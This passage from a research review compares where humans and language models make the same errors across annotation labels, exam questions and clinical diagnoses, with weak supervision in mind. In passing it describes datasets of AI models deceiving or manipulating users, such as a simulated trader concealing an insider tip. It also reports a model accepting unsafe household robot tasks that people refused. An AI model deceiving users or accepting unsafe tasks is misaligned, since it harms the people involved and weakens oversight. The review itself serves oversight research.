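Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had earlier run a similar comparison with 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Their items included long reading passages, factual questions, difficult exam questions and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. On 952 test items, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. Only the people were right on 8.9% of items. The rest of the table is derived from this last figure, assuming it refers to the same 952 items.

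| Share of items | Shi and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 49.8% | 41.0% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% | 8.9% |
| Only the model right | 15.5% | 27.9% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| Both wrong, expected by chance | 13.0% | 15.6% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.26 |

In both studies, people and the model shared more errors than chance would produce, 1.7 times as many in the first and 1.4 times as many in the second. In the first study, Sonnet was wrong on 59% of the items that the people got wrong, compared with 35% of all items. But the people were right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong.

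Some of this overlap arises because the studies pool easy and hard datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Xu and colleagues found that people were right on 12.5% of items and the model on 19.3%. On transcripts in which an assistant may be manipulating a user, people and the model were each right on more than 80% of items. If errors were unrelated within each dataset, these differences alone would raise the expected share of items that both get wrong from 15.6% to about 19.1%, an increase equal to roughly half the excess over chance.

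The same calculation gives a different result for the 3,163 test items in the study by Shi and colleagues. Differences between datasets raise the expected share of joint failures only from 11.7% to about 13.4%, but the actual share was 20.9%. Most of the overlap therefore comes from within datasets. People and Sonnet may struggle with the same items or make similar mistakes, or some of the reference labels may be wrong.

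Wrong labels may explain some of the shared errors in the household robot dataset. People and Sonnet were both wrong on 11.7% of its test items, compared with 3.3% expected by chance, the largest ratio of any dataset. Shi and colleagues find one item's label debatable because it requires the robot to refuse to slice a potato without guidance. A standard of 90% accuracy would allow up to a tenth of the labels to be wrong, which could account for most of the excess overlap. Until someone relabels the items that both got wrong, the high overlap on this dataset is hard to interpret.

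In the same study, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more correlated with each other than with the people's. On the test items, the correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between each model and the people. Sonnet shared errors with Gemini on 25.1% of items and with the people on 20.9%. The three were about equally accurate (between 64.6% and 67.0%), so differences in accuracy can't explain the gap. On seven of the eight datasets, the people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

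This is a reason for caution when using one model in place of a person to check another model. Testing with Gemini instead of people would have overstated how many of Sonnet's errors people miss. However, Gemini was about as capable as Sonnet on these tasks, so the result doesn't show how a much smaller model would compare. The natural benchmark for the 0.41 would be the correlation between two separate groups of people.

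The human labels in these studies are decided by vote, which affects how much human and model errors overlap. Voting removes many of the errors that only one person makes but keeps those that most people make. It raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study and from 43.5% to 49.9% in Xu and colleagues' study. A single annotator makes more errors, and many of the extra errors are probably unrelated to the model's, so kappa between a model and one person may be lower than the figures in the table.

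Both studies also chose difficult tasks on purpose. Shi and colleagues rejected datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, since there would be little left for people to correct. Researchers should not expect a shared error rate of 22% in ordinary annotation work. The human annotators were not specialists, and experts might have had very different results on the exam questions.

### Where people and models differ

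The errors that people and models did not share followed patterns. In one set of deception items, a simulated trader receives an insider tip and reports to a manager. Sonnet was more likely than the people to call these reports deceptive. It wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that the people judged correctly, while the people wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the people missed, and the people caught none that Sonnet missed. With specific household instructions, Sonnet was more likely to accept unsafe tasks. It accepted 48 that the people correctly refused, while the people accepted only two that Sonnet correctly refused.

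Xu and colleagues also found that, in the dataset of factual questions that call for a web search, all 12 test items that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong needed only one lookup. The model did better when a question required chaining several facts. In the manipulation transcripts, people were better at detecting social pressure, and the model was better at detecting technical threats.

Such patterns suggest that one could assign each item to whichever labeler is likely to be right. Always knowing whether to trust the people or Sonnet would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but in practice this is difficult to predict. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups that used confidence to choose between people and a model. Even with the best rule for each setup, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two labelers. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried gained 0.4 points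 over the model alone, but their study was too small to distinguish this gain from zero.

The main obstacle to combining human and model labels was that the models' confidence scores often didn't show which answers were wrong. On the deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The fact-checking model's confidence scores were more useful, which is why such a simple rule worked for Jain and colleagues. Combining labels therefore improves accuracy only if the labelers make different errors and there is a way to tell which labeler to trust. A study that reports only the combined accuracy can't separate the effects of these two conditions.

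### Whether ambiguity misleads both

The annotation studies partly support the idea that people and models make the same errors because some texts can be read in two ways. In the study of political science texts, clearer instructions raised agreement, which also suggests that ambiguity contributes to shared errors.

He and colleagues examined 200 of the crowd's errors and 200 of GPT-4's, and one of the researchers assigned each a main cause. Ambiguity was the largest identifiable cause for both, accounting for 32.5% of the crowd's errors and 41% of GPT-4's. Typically, an ambiguous segment mentioned both the purpose and the method of a study. Segments that made sense only in context accounted for 26.5% of GPT-4's errors and 13.5% of the crowd's. Another 41% of the crowd's errors fitted none of the named causes, compared with 15% of GPT-4's. Some of these crowd errors may have been due to carelessness,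 which would not be expected of a model.

These figures don't show that ambiguity misled the crowd and GPT-4 on the same segments, because the two samples were separate. If the percentages hold for all the errors, the crowd made about 191 errors on ambiguous segments and GPT-4 about 214, but the two sets could overlap almost entirely or not at all. The researchers also didn't check how many correctly labeled segments were ambiguous. If 35% of them were, ambiguity would hardly be a cause of error.

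Even when a person and a model both find a text ambiguous, they may not both mislabel it. Suppose a segment has two defensible labels, only one of which is the reference label, and the person and the model each pick between them independently at random. Each will be wrong half the time, but both will be wrong only a quarter of the time. Ambiguity produces many joint errors only if people and models tend to favor the same reading and the reference label reflects the other.

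In a rough test using the dataset of paired replies, close choices affected the people and Sonnet differently. Some of the pairs were nearly identical, which made the choice close. The people and Sonnet disagreed on about 40% of these pairs and about 40% of the others. The people were right in 42 of the 67 disagreements on close pairs, while Sonnet was right in 75 of the 103 on the others.

One weakness of this test is that the reference label was the preference of the person who had held the original conversation, but the raters and models did not see all of that conversation. In one item, a user asked about bad effects of music on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a movie the user had watched. The original user preferred that reply, and so did all three human raters. Both models chose the other, and Sonnet's explanation was that the question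 about the movie seemed out of place. It is unclear whether the models made a mistake or only lacked information.

The rechecked labels in the TRUE datasets suggest that many disputed items are difficult but not ambiguous. The two experts who relabeled these items agreed on 75.7% of them at first and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. Treating every disagreement as ambiguity would therefore mean overlooking many mistakes by people and models.

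Ambiguity plausibly misleads both people and models on average. To test this item by item, researchers would need to rate the ambiguity of a sample of texts before looking at any labels, then count the four outcomes separately for clear and ambiguous texts.

### When people see the model's answers

All of these comparisons assume that people formed their own judgments. Shi and colleagues also had other groups label the items with a model's help, and these groups' errors overlapped much more with the model's. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right.

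These figures imply that the shared error rate rose from 22.0% to about 27.6%, and kappa from 0.39 to about 0.62, even though the raters were about as accurate with the help as without it. The researchers didn't assign raters to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may account for part of the change. Still, Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on items where GPT-5-mini was unsure. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

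In the fact-checking study, people relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found. The combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when people had this second kind of help on the 280 uncertain sentences. Seeing the evidence apparently lets people catch mistakes they would have repeated after seeing a verdict, although Jain and colleagues found that even this help stopped working as raters gained practice.

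People may also use a model without the researchers' knowledge. Xu and colleagues allowed participants to consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Shi and colleagues prohibited outside help for the household robot tasks, but most of their other instructions didn't mention web searches, and the researchers don't know what participants used. He and colleagues thought workers were unlikely to paste each segment into a chatbot, since labeling took only seconds, but could not prevent it. If some participants copied from a model, the measured overlap is higher than it would be for people working alone.

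## Exams taken by students and by models

In most annotation studies, only a few people label each item, so their labels give at best a rough idea of how hard the item is for people in general. Exams can give a better estimate because hundreds of students may answer the same question. Exam questions also have an answer key and usually at least four options, so researchers can test separately whether students and models fail on the same questions and whether they choose the same wrong answers.

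### Ranking questions by difficulty

The share of students who get a question wrong is a simple measure of its difficulty, but it depends on who took the exam. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, separates the item's difficulty from the test-taker's ability:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

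Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave four exams to 21 language models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and treated the models as a class of students. They used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each item was for the language models, then compared that with how hard it was for real students. The items in one exam came from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and more than 300 medical students had answered each one. The other exams were a Cambridge test of English reading and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test.

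| Exam | Items | Rank correlation between student and model difficulty | All items: solved by over 90% of models | Students' hardest third: solved by over 90% of models | Students' easiest third: failed by most models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
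| SAT math | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the items had exactly the same order of difficulty for students and models, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. Many items were hard for students and easy for nearly all the models, but almost none were easy for students and hard for most models.

### When models get nearly everything right

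When language models score very high, it is difficult to tell whether they and students find the same items hard. Suppose they do, and the Rasch model describes both perfectly. A student with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 2. For a language model with an ability of 6, the chances are 99.8% and 98.2%. The language model would make so few mistakes, even on the harder items, that we could learn little from them about which items are hard.

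About 504 of the 667 medical exam items were each solved by over 90% of the 21 models, which means by 19, 20 or 21 of them. The Rasch model gives items with the same number of correct answers the same difficulty, as long as every language model answers every item. These items therefore share just three difficulty values, and a single lucky guess can move an item from one value to another.

However, these ties can't fully explain a correlation as low as 0.13. Even if all 504 items were tied, the correlation could still reach about 0.75 if the other 163 were the ones students found hardest, in the same order. Those 163 medical items gave several models trouble, but only about 66 of them were in the hardest third for students, compared with about 54 expected by chance.

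Some of those errors may have had little to do with how hard the items were. OpenAI's o4-mini got 78% of the medical items right, compared with 93% for the older GPT-4o mini. The lower score could reflect a problem such as answers in the wrong format.

The probability a model gives to the correct answer can vary between questions even when the model is always right, so it can be useful when scores are near perfect. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) measured this probability for 13 openly available models on two medical exams, one of which used the same licensing items. The correlation between a model's correctness and item difficulty for students was no higher than 0.27 on either exam. Using the probability of the correct answer raised the best correlation to 0.33 on the licensing items and 0.39 on an exam for physician assistants.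 These figures are probably slightly inflated because they come from the best of 13 models. The correlations are higher than in the study by Li and colleagues, but still modest.

### Whether smaller models fail more like students

Weak supervisors, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher in Anthropic's project, are often far smaller than most of these models. Small models make enough mistakes for a pattern to show. Llama 2 7B, the weakest model in the study by Li and colleagues, got 71% of the medical items right but only 40% of the Cambridge items and 23% of the SAT math items. A weak model's mistakes might therefore match what humans find difficult more closely than a near-perfect model's do. But a model that is close to guessing gets many items right or wrong by luck, which also weakens the correlation.

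Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) provide the best evidence on model size in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* They tested 18 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the Cambridge reading items and on US national tests of reading, history and economics. They also used probabilities, adjusted to reduce the models' overconfidence. On the easiest Cambridge level, correlations between the probability of the correct answer and the share of students who answered correctly ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Correlations were mostly lower on the national tests, and negative on some fourth-grade history items. Model size had no clear effect. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled students, which matters for panels of models.

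So there is little reason to expect a small model to fail on the same items as people just because it is small. But none of these studies quite reproduces a weak supervisor, because the models were tested without first being trained on reference labels for the task, and that training could change which items a model gets wrong.

Pooling models can also hide errors that only one of them makes. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models a 21-question physics test that had not appeared online, so the models could not have memorized it. They asked each question 30 times and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year students. One question was about how fast a drone crossing a river would appear to move to someone on a passing boat. About 84% of students got it right. Gemini 3 Flash was right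 in 93% of its runs, but GPT-5.2 was wrong in all 30 because it misread the drawing, and turning on its reasoning mode barely helped.

Li and colleagues count an item as easy for students and hard for models only if most of their 21 models failed it. An individual model could therefore fail often on easy questions despite their figures of 0% to 1.3%. Someone who uses one small model as a supervisor needs to know about that model's failures.

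### Difficulty across thousands of models

With only 21 models, a few unusual ones could distort the ranking. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, avoided this problem by collecting published results for more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. They wanted to know whether training a model on easy items helps it with hard ones, or the reverse. They used the Rasch model to sort items by how hard they were for models, then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels and less as the difference in difficulty grew.

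The study also tested whether several human-based measures, including school grade, expert ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps, correlated with how difficult questions were for models. Most of the correlations were weak, and they varied between benchmarks. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on a set of grade-school math problems but −0.08 on a set of competition problems.

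This is weaker evidence about shared mistakes than the exam studies, because none of these measures records whether people got the items right. Students don't necessarily miss a question more often because it comes from a higher grade, and the human-based measures didn't consistently agree with one another. The study does show that grade levels and expert ratings are poor predictors of where models fail.

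### Asking a model to act as a weaker student

Li and colleagues tried to lower models' exam scores with prompts such as "You are a weak student with low-level medical proficiency." Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 fell from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical items. The largest drop was 5.5 points, for Llama 2 13B on the same exam, and some models did slightly better when told to be weak.

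More detailed role-play can work better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 math questions from the US national tests. They simulated classes of 300 students at four official skill levels, with a description of what students at each level can do. When they averaged three of Google's Gemma models, the share of simulated students who answered each question correctly correlated with the real share at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

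Acquaye and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that models weaker at math tend to simulate students better. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3-8B answered 83% and 81% of the questions correctly, but the Gemma model's correlations with student results were above 0.70 in every grade, while the Llama model's were between 0.42 and 0.44. Qwen3-4B answered 93% correctly and still simulated students better than the Llama model did. Differences between model families seem to matter at least as much as mathematical ability.

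*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the most detailed prompts. Zhou and colleagues took 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered, and listed five skills the problems require, such as borrowing from a whole number. Each prompt gave the model a profile of the skills its simulated student had mastered. Without profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only 5 different sets of answers in 536 attempts, and 64% of the attempts were entirely correct. With profiles, it produced 133 different sets, while the real students produced 267. For Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode, profiles raised the rank correlation between problem difficulty for the model and for the students from 0.24 to 0.86. The correlation reached 0.90 when the mix of profiles was matched to the real students.

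Much of that improvement probably comes from information in the prompts. Experts had already worked out which skills the test requires, and more of the simulated students will fail a problem that needs more of those skills. The test had only 15 problems on one narrow topic, so it is also unclear how well the method would work elsewhere. Still, a capable model can evidently be made to fail on roughly the same problems as people if someone can describe what people don't know, which is different from a model failing on those problems naturally.

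Models can also predict how hard items are for people without making the same mistakes people make. When Li and colleagues asked models to rate how hard the items were for students, the ratings correlated with actual difficulty at 0.28 on average and at 0.44 for the best model, GPT-4.1. Xiong and colleagues found correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 on their two medical exams with Claude Opus 5. These results give limited support to Burns and colleagues' suggestion that strong models may learn to anticipate people's errors.

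### Choosing the same wrong answer

Even if students and models tend to fail on different questions, they may choose the same wrong answer when both fail. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them got it right. For each of ten models, they then looked at the questions it got wrong. The table gives the results for five of the models.

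| Model | Questions wrong | Chose students' most common wrong answer | Chose second most common | Chose least common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 32.6% | 15.8% |
| Llama 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 33.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 794 | 56.5% | 28.1% | 15.4% |
| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 30.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 25.1% | 15.6% |

Choosing evenly among three wrong answers would give 33% in each of the last three columns. All the models favored the wrong answer that students chose most often, and the largest model did so only slightly more than the smallest.

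Liu and colleagues also calculate an alignment score, which gives partial credit for choosing a less common wrong answer. The score for a question is the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer, divided by the share who chose the most common wrong answer. In the paper's example, 30% of students choose B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, all of which are wrong. A model would score 1 for choosing B, 0.67 (20 ÷ 30) for C and 0.5 for D.

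The models' average scores were between 0.73 and 0.80. In the example, a model that picked at random among the three wrong answers would average 0.72. Chance scores are lower when one wrong answer is much more popular than the others, and the paper's other figures imply that random picks would score about 0.6 on its actual questions. The models therefore beat chance by only about 0.13 to 0.20.

A comparison with students is more useful. In the example, 65% of students are wrong and 30% choose B, so B accounts for 46% of the wrong answers. Across the whole set, the paper's figures imply that the most common wrong answer accounts for at least about half of students' wrong answers. By this rough estimate, models and students are about equally likely to choose the most common wrong answer when they make a mistake.

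The result depended on how the models answered. For the figures in the table, each model was shown all four options and chose a letter. When Liu and colleagues instead had the models score each answer's text without showing them the other options, the models chose the most common wrong answer only 39% to 44% of the time. Showing the options together may make models more likely to choose a particular wrong answer, as it may for students.

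Wrong answer keys could also raise these figures, especially for strong models. If 2% of the keys were wrong, about 64 questions would be affected. If Qwen 72B and most students gave the truly correct answer to all of them, the researchers would record 64 errors for the model, each matching the students' most common "wrong" answer. Without those questions, the model's rate would fall from 59% to about 52%, the same as for Qwen 0.5B. The small increase with size is therefore weak evidence that larger models make more human-like mistakes.

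### Evidence that the wrong answers differ

Other studies have found less agreement on wrong answers. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for all four options with the share of students who chose each one. Almost none of the models did significantly better than a simple baseline that treated all the wrong answers as equally tempting. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because a model can pick the most popular wrong answer more often than chance and still estimate poorly how many students choose each one.

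In the simulated math classes, the most popular wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of items. Acquaye and colleagues put the chance rate at 25% for four options and 20% for five. These rates should be 33% and 25%, because the correct answer can't be the most popular wrong one. The weakest results are therefore close to chance. This may be because the models were simulating mistakes rather than making their own. A model that can solve a problem may pick a wrong answer that wouldn't tempt real students who get the problem wrong.

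The models' errors were least human-like on the physics test. Across the three models, there were 20 cases in which a model got a question wrong at least once. The model's most common wrong answer matched the students' in 7 of them, roughly what chance would produce. In 9 cases, a model gave the same wrong answer in at least 40% of its runs, and it was never the students' most common wrong answer. Tufino and colleagues traced most of the errors to misread drawings. Students rarely misread drawings the way the models do, so there is no reason to expect the same wrong answers from both.

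### How both findings can be true

The reason someone misses a question can differ from the reason they choose a particular wrong answer. A medical student may miss a question because they never learned a rare side effect that appears many times in a model's training data. The model may fail a different question that most students can answer. But when either can't identify the right answer, they have to choose among the same options, and one wrong option may look more plausible than the others. This would explain why models of very different sizes favor the students' most common wrong answer, even though the difficulty rankings for models and students match only loosely. It would also explain why the agreement disappears when a model's mistake comes from misreading a picture.

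No study here fully tests this explanation. Li and colleagues compared which items were hard but not which wrong answers the models chose. Liu and colleagues looked only at questions a model had got wrong, so their result is compatible with almost any amount of overlap between the questions that students and models miss. The studies also used different exams and models.

Having one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others may only slightly increase the total number of matching errors. Suppose a student gets 60 of 100 questions right, a model gets 80 right, and which questions the student misses is unrelated to which the model misses. They will both miss about 8. If each, when wrong, chooses the most tempting wrong answer 55% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, they will give the same wrong answer on about 3.2 of those 8 questions. If all three wrong answers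 were equally tempting, they would do so on about 2.7. Overlap in which questions they miss could change the total more, because the number they both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

### Test-takers and paid annotators

These results have limited implications for annotation because students taking an exam differ from paid annotators. The students in these studies include children, people learning English, and medical students who had spent years preparing, and most had studied the subject. Annotators often learn a task from a few pages of guidelines and then repeat it hundreds of times, so their errors may come from fatigue or from misunderstanding the guidelines. Students answer each question once and have less opportunity to make either kind of error.

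Exam questions also differ from annotation items. Xiong and colleagues note that the guidelines for writing medical exam questions discourage irrelevant detail and misleading information. Careful writing should remove some of the ambiguity that causes many annotation errors. Exam writers also design wrong answers to tempt people, whereas labels such as "positive", "negative" and "neutral" are not designed to do so, so the tendency to choose the same wrong answer may be weaker in annotation.

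Exam organizations rarely publish individual students' answers, so most of these studies compare models with the results of a whole group. A question can be moderately hard for a group, with 40% of students missing it, whereas a single student gets it either right or wrong. The correlations are therefore not directly comparable with the kappa between a model and one annotator.

The exam results are most relevant to annotation that depends on specialist knowledge, such as checking whether a model's medical or scientific answers are correct. A human supervisor may fail at this work because they don't know a fact that even a fairly weak model has learned. Exam results are much less relevant to labeling the tone of a tweet or the topic of a sentence.

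## Patient cases judged by physicians and by models

In several studies, physicians and language models read the same written patient cases and named a diagnosis in their own words, as physicians must in practice, rather than choosing from a few options as on an exam. These studies include some of the largest comparisons between models and trained experts.

### Two thousand written cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals post cases for others to solve. Each case is a vignette, a short description of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. About 3,700 physicians had submitted 40,762 responses, or roughly 19 per case. Most were residents, who are still in training, and over a third were fully qualified attending physicians.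 The two groups performed about equally well.

Five models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) received the same information. Each had to list its five most probable diagnoses in order. Physicians could also enter a ranked list, but a single diagnosis was enough. The person who submitted the case provided the reference label, and a panel of licensed professionals checked it.

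Zöller and colleagues count a case as missed if the correct diagnosis is not among the first five diagnoses given. Physicians missed 49% of cases on average, while the models missed between 34% and 54%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may favor cases with teaching value. The comparison somewhat favors the models, since each model had five chances to be right and a physician who entered one diagnosis had only one.

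### How many misses were shared

When the models missed a diagnosis, individual physicians named it in "30% to 38%" of cases. How often both missed it depends heavily on whether this is a share of all cases or only of the cases the model missed. The most accurate model missed 34% of cases. If physicians had caught misses amounting to 30% of all cases, both would have missed only 4%. If they caught 30% of the model's misses, both missed about 24% of all cases.

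Other figures in the paper show that this percentage is a share of the misses. When physicians missed a diagnosis, the models named it in 31% to 51% of cases. The 51% can't be a share of all cases, because physicians missed only 49% of them. The two sets of figures also agree if both are shares of misses. The most accurate model missed 34% of cases, and physicians missed 70% of those, which is 24% of all cases. Physicians missed 49% of cases, and the model missed 49% of those, which is also 24% of all cases.

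The table applies this reading to the models with the fewest and the most misses, on the assumption that the lowest and highest figures in each range belong to these two models.

| Share of cases | Model with fewest misses | Model with most misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both named the diagnosis | 41% | 31% |
| Only the physician named it | 10% | 20% |
| Only the model named it | 25% | 15% |
| Both missed it | 24% | 34% |
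| Both missed it, expected by chance | 17% | 26% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Physicians and models tended to miss the same cases, although Zöller and colleagues describe their errors as complementary. Physicians named about a third of the diagnoses that the models missed, compared with 51% of the diagnoses in all cases. If the errors had been unrelated, the two shares would have been the same. The kappa of about 0.3 is similar to the values from the annotation studies, and some of it probably comes from mixing easy and hard cases. The paper doesn't report the kappa between two physicians, which would show whether 0.3 is high for this task.

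The overlap was more noticeable when Zöller and colleagues combined the answers of five physicians. These groups missed only 22% of cases, and the models also missed 68% to 83% of those. As with majority votes, the misses that remain after combining answers are mostly on cases that many physicians find hard.

### Naming the same wrong diagnosis

Two models ranked the same diagnosis first more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both members of a pair were wrong. A second model is therefore more likely than a physician to repeat a model's wrong diagnosis.

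Zöller and colleagues also found that physicians and models agreed less often when both were wrong than overall. This is weaker evidence that their errors differ, because the overall figure includes cases where both were right and so usually gave the same answer.

It is hard to estimate how often two labelers would agree on a wrong diagnosis by chance. They would almost never match if they picked at random from the 18,130 different diagnoses that physicians and models named across the dataset. But only a few diseases fit any particular patient, and one of them may be an obvious but wrong choice.

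The results also depend on the software used to match diagnoses that are worded differently but mean the same thing. It found an exact entry in a standard medical vocabulary for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models', and assigned the rest to the closest entry. If a physician names a disease and a model names one of its subtypes, the software may count these as different answers. Models may also word their diagnoses more like one another than like physicians do, which would exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of pairs.

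### Why adding a physician still helped

Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician's answers improved every model's results. It even improved the combined answers of all five models, which on their own had outperformed 85% of the physicians. The method of combining answers helps explain why. A diagnosis gets 1 point if a physician or model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The method multiplies these points by a weight that reflects how accurate that physician or model was on other cases, then adds them up.

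Suppose a model has a weight of 1 and a physician has a weight of 0.8. The model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the physician lists only the blood clot. Pneumonia scores 1 and the blood clot scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the blood clot ranks first. If the physician had instead named a disease that wasn't on the model's list, it would have scored 0.8 and ranked second, behind pneumonia.

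In this example, the physician can move a diagnosis up the model's list or add a new one, but can't replace the model's first choice with something the model never considered. A physician's unusual mistake therefore does little harm, and a correct diagnosis that the model ranked too low can move to first place. When the models missed a diagnosis completely, physicians who named it usually put it first, so it has a good chance of making the combined list. The gain was smallest for the most accurate model, which had fewer misses to correct.

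This method works only if correct answers tend to agree and wrong answers tend to differ. If the physician and the model both rank the same wrong disease first, that disease scores 1.8, and it is almost impossible for another to score higher.

### Cases that nobody solved

More recent models miss fewer diagnoses, but they still miss some. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. One was Doctorina, a medical product to which some of the authors have ties. The others were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K3. Eight physicians handled 30 cases each. The physicians and AI systems had to question a patient simulated by another language model before giving a diagnosis.

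The five AI systems put the reference diagnosis first in 67% to 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians. All the systems were wrong on eight cases. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened less than once in 150 cases. In seven of the eight, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. If physicians had been no more likely to fail on these cases than on others, this would have happened in about three of the eight at most.

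*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. The researchers wrote one short case for each of 40 rare bone, joint or muscle diseases and gave the cases to four models and 42 orthopedic physicians, 15 of them senior. Three of the models each got 36 cases right, and the study compares one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the physicians. A group of physicians counted as solving a case if more than half of its members were right.

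| Who solved the case | Cases out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Senior physicians, less senior physicians and the model | 16 |
| Senior physicians and the model | 7 |
| Only the model | 13 |
| Nobody | 4 |

The model missed only four cases, and both groups of physicians missed all four. If the errors had been unrelated, the senior group would have missed only one or two of those four. Kappa between the senior group and the model is only 0.26, but that is the highest value possible given how far apart their accuracies are.

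### Whether stronger models leave errors that people share

These results suggest that as models improve, experts also make a growing share of the mistakes that remain. The older study offers some support, since the physician also missed 62% of the cases that the least accurate model missed and 70% of those that the most accurate model missed. The stronger model shared fewer errors with physicians in total, because it made fewer errors, but physicians could correct a smaller proportion of them. This would happen if models first stop failing on the cases that people find easy. It also fits the exam results, where almost no questions were easy for students and hard for most models.

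The two recent samples, seven out of eight and four out of four, are too small to show how large that proportion is. Both are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half to nearly all. There are also several reasons to doubt that all of these cases are real blind spots.

Some of the reference labels may be wrong or too narrow. In the Polish study, the case writers listed other acceptable diagnoses for each patient, but choosing one of these still counted as an error. Doctorina's first choice was outside the accepted list in only four of the 150 cases. Doctorina therefore named a diagnosis the writers considered acceptable in at least four of the eight cases that all the systems missed.

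The orthopedic study also used strict scoring, which counted a broader or narrower name for the correct disease as wrong, with two exceptions. Majority voting also hides individual successes, because a case that "nobody" solved could still have been solved by up to 13 of the 27 less senior physicians and 7 of the 15 senior ones. The model's answers could still help with a case it had got wrong. One of the four cases was asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a disease that restricts chest growth. The model had listed it as an alternative, and most of the senior physicians chose it after seeing the model's list.

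In the Polish study, only one or two physicians saw each case, so another physician might have solved some of the seven. The AI systems' answers also vary between attempts. When Nkansah and colleagues reran Doctorina on all 150 cases, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in 22 of them, so the same systems might have solved some of the eight cases on another attempt.

Amoei and colleagues cite a 2024 study of breast cancer screening by X-ray, in which the lesions that radiologists found hard to diagnose were also hard for AI. However, they know of no hospital that has published the four outcomes for its own clinicians and a language model on its own cases. Existing studies suggest that experts often share a strong model's mistakes on difficult written cases, but they can't show how many patients this would affect in practice.

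### Keeping the two judgments separate

In most of the comparisons above, physicians and models answered without seeing each other's work. In a hospital, a physician may instead tell the model what they suspect and ask for a second opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of consulting a model, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for the study. In one group, the physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they first wrote down three diagnoses and then pasted them into the model along with the case.

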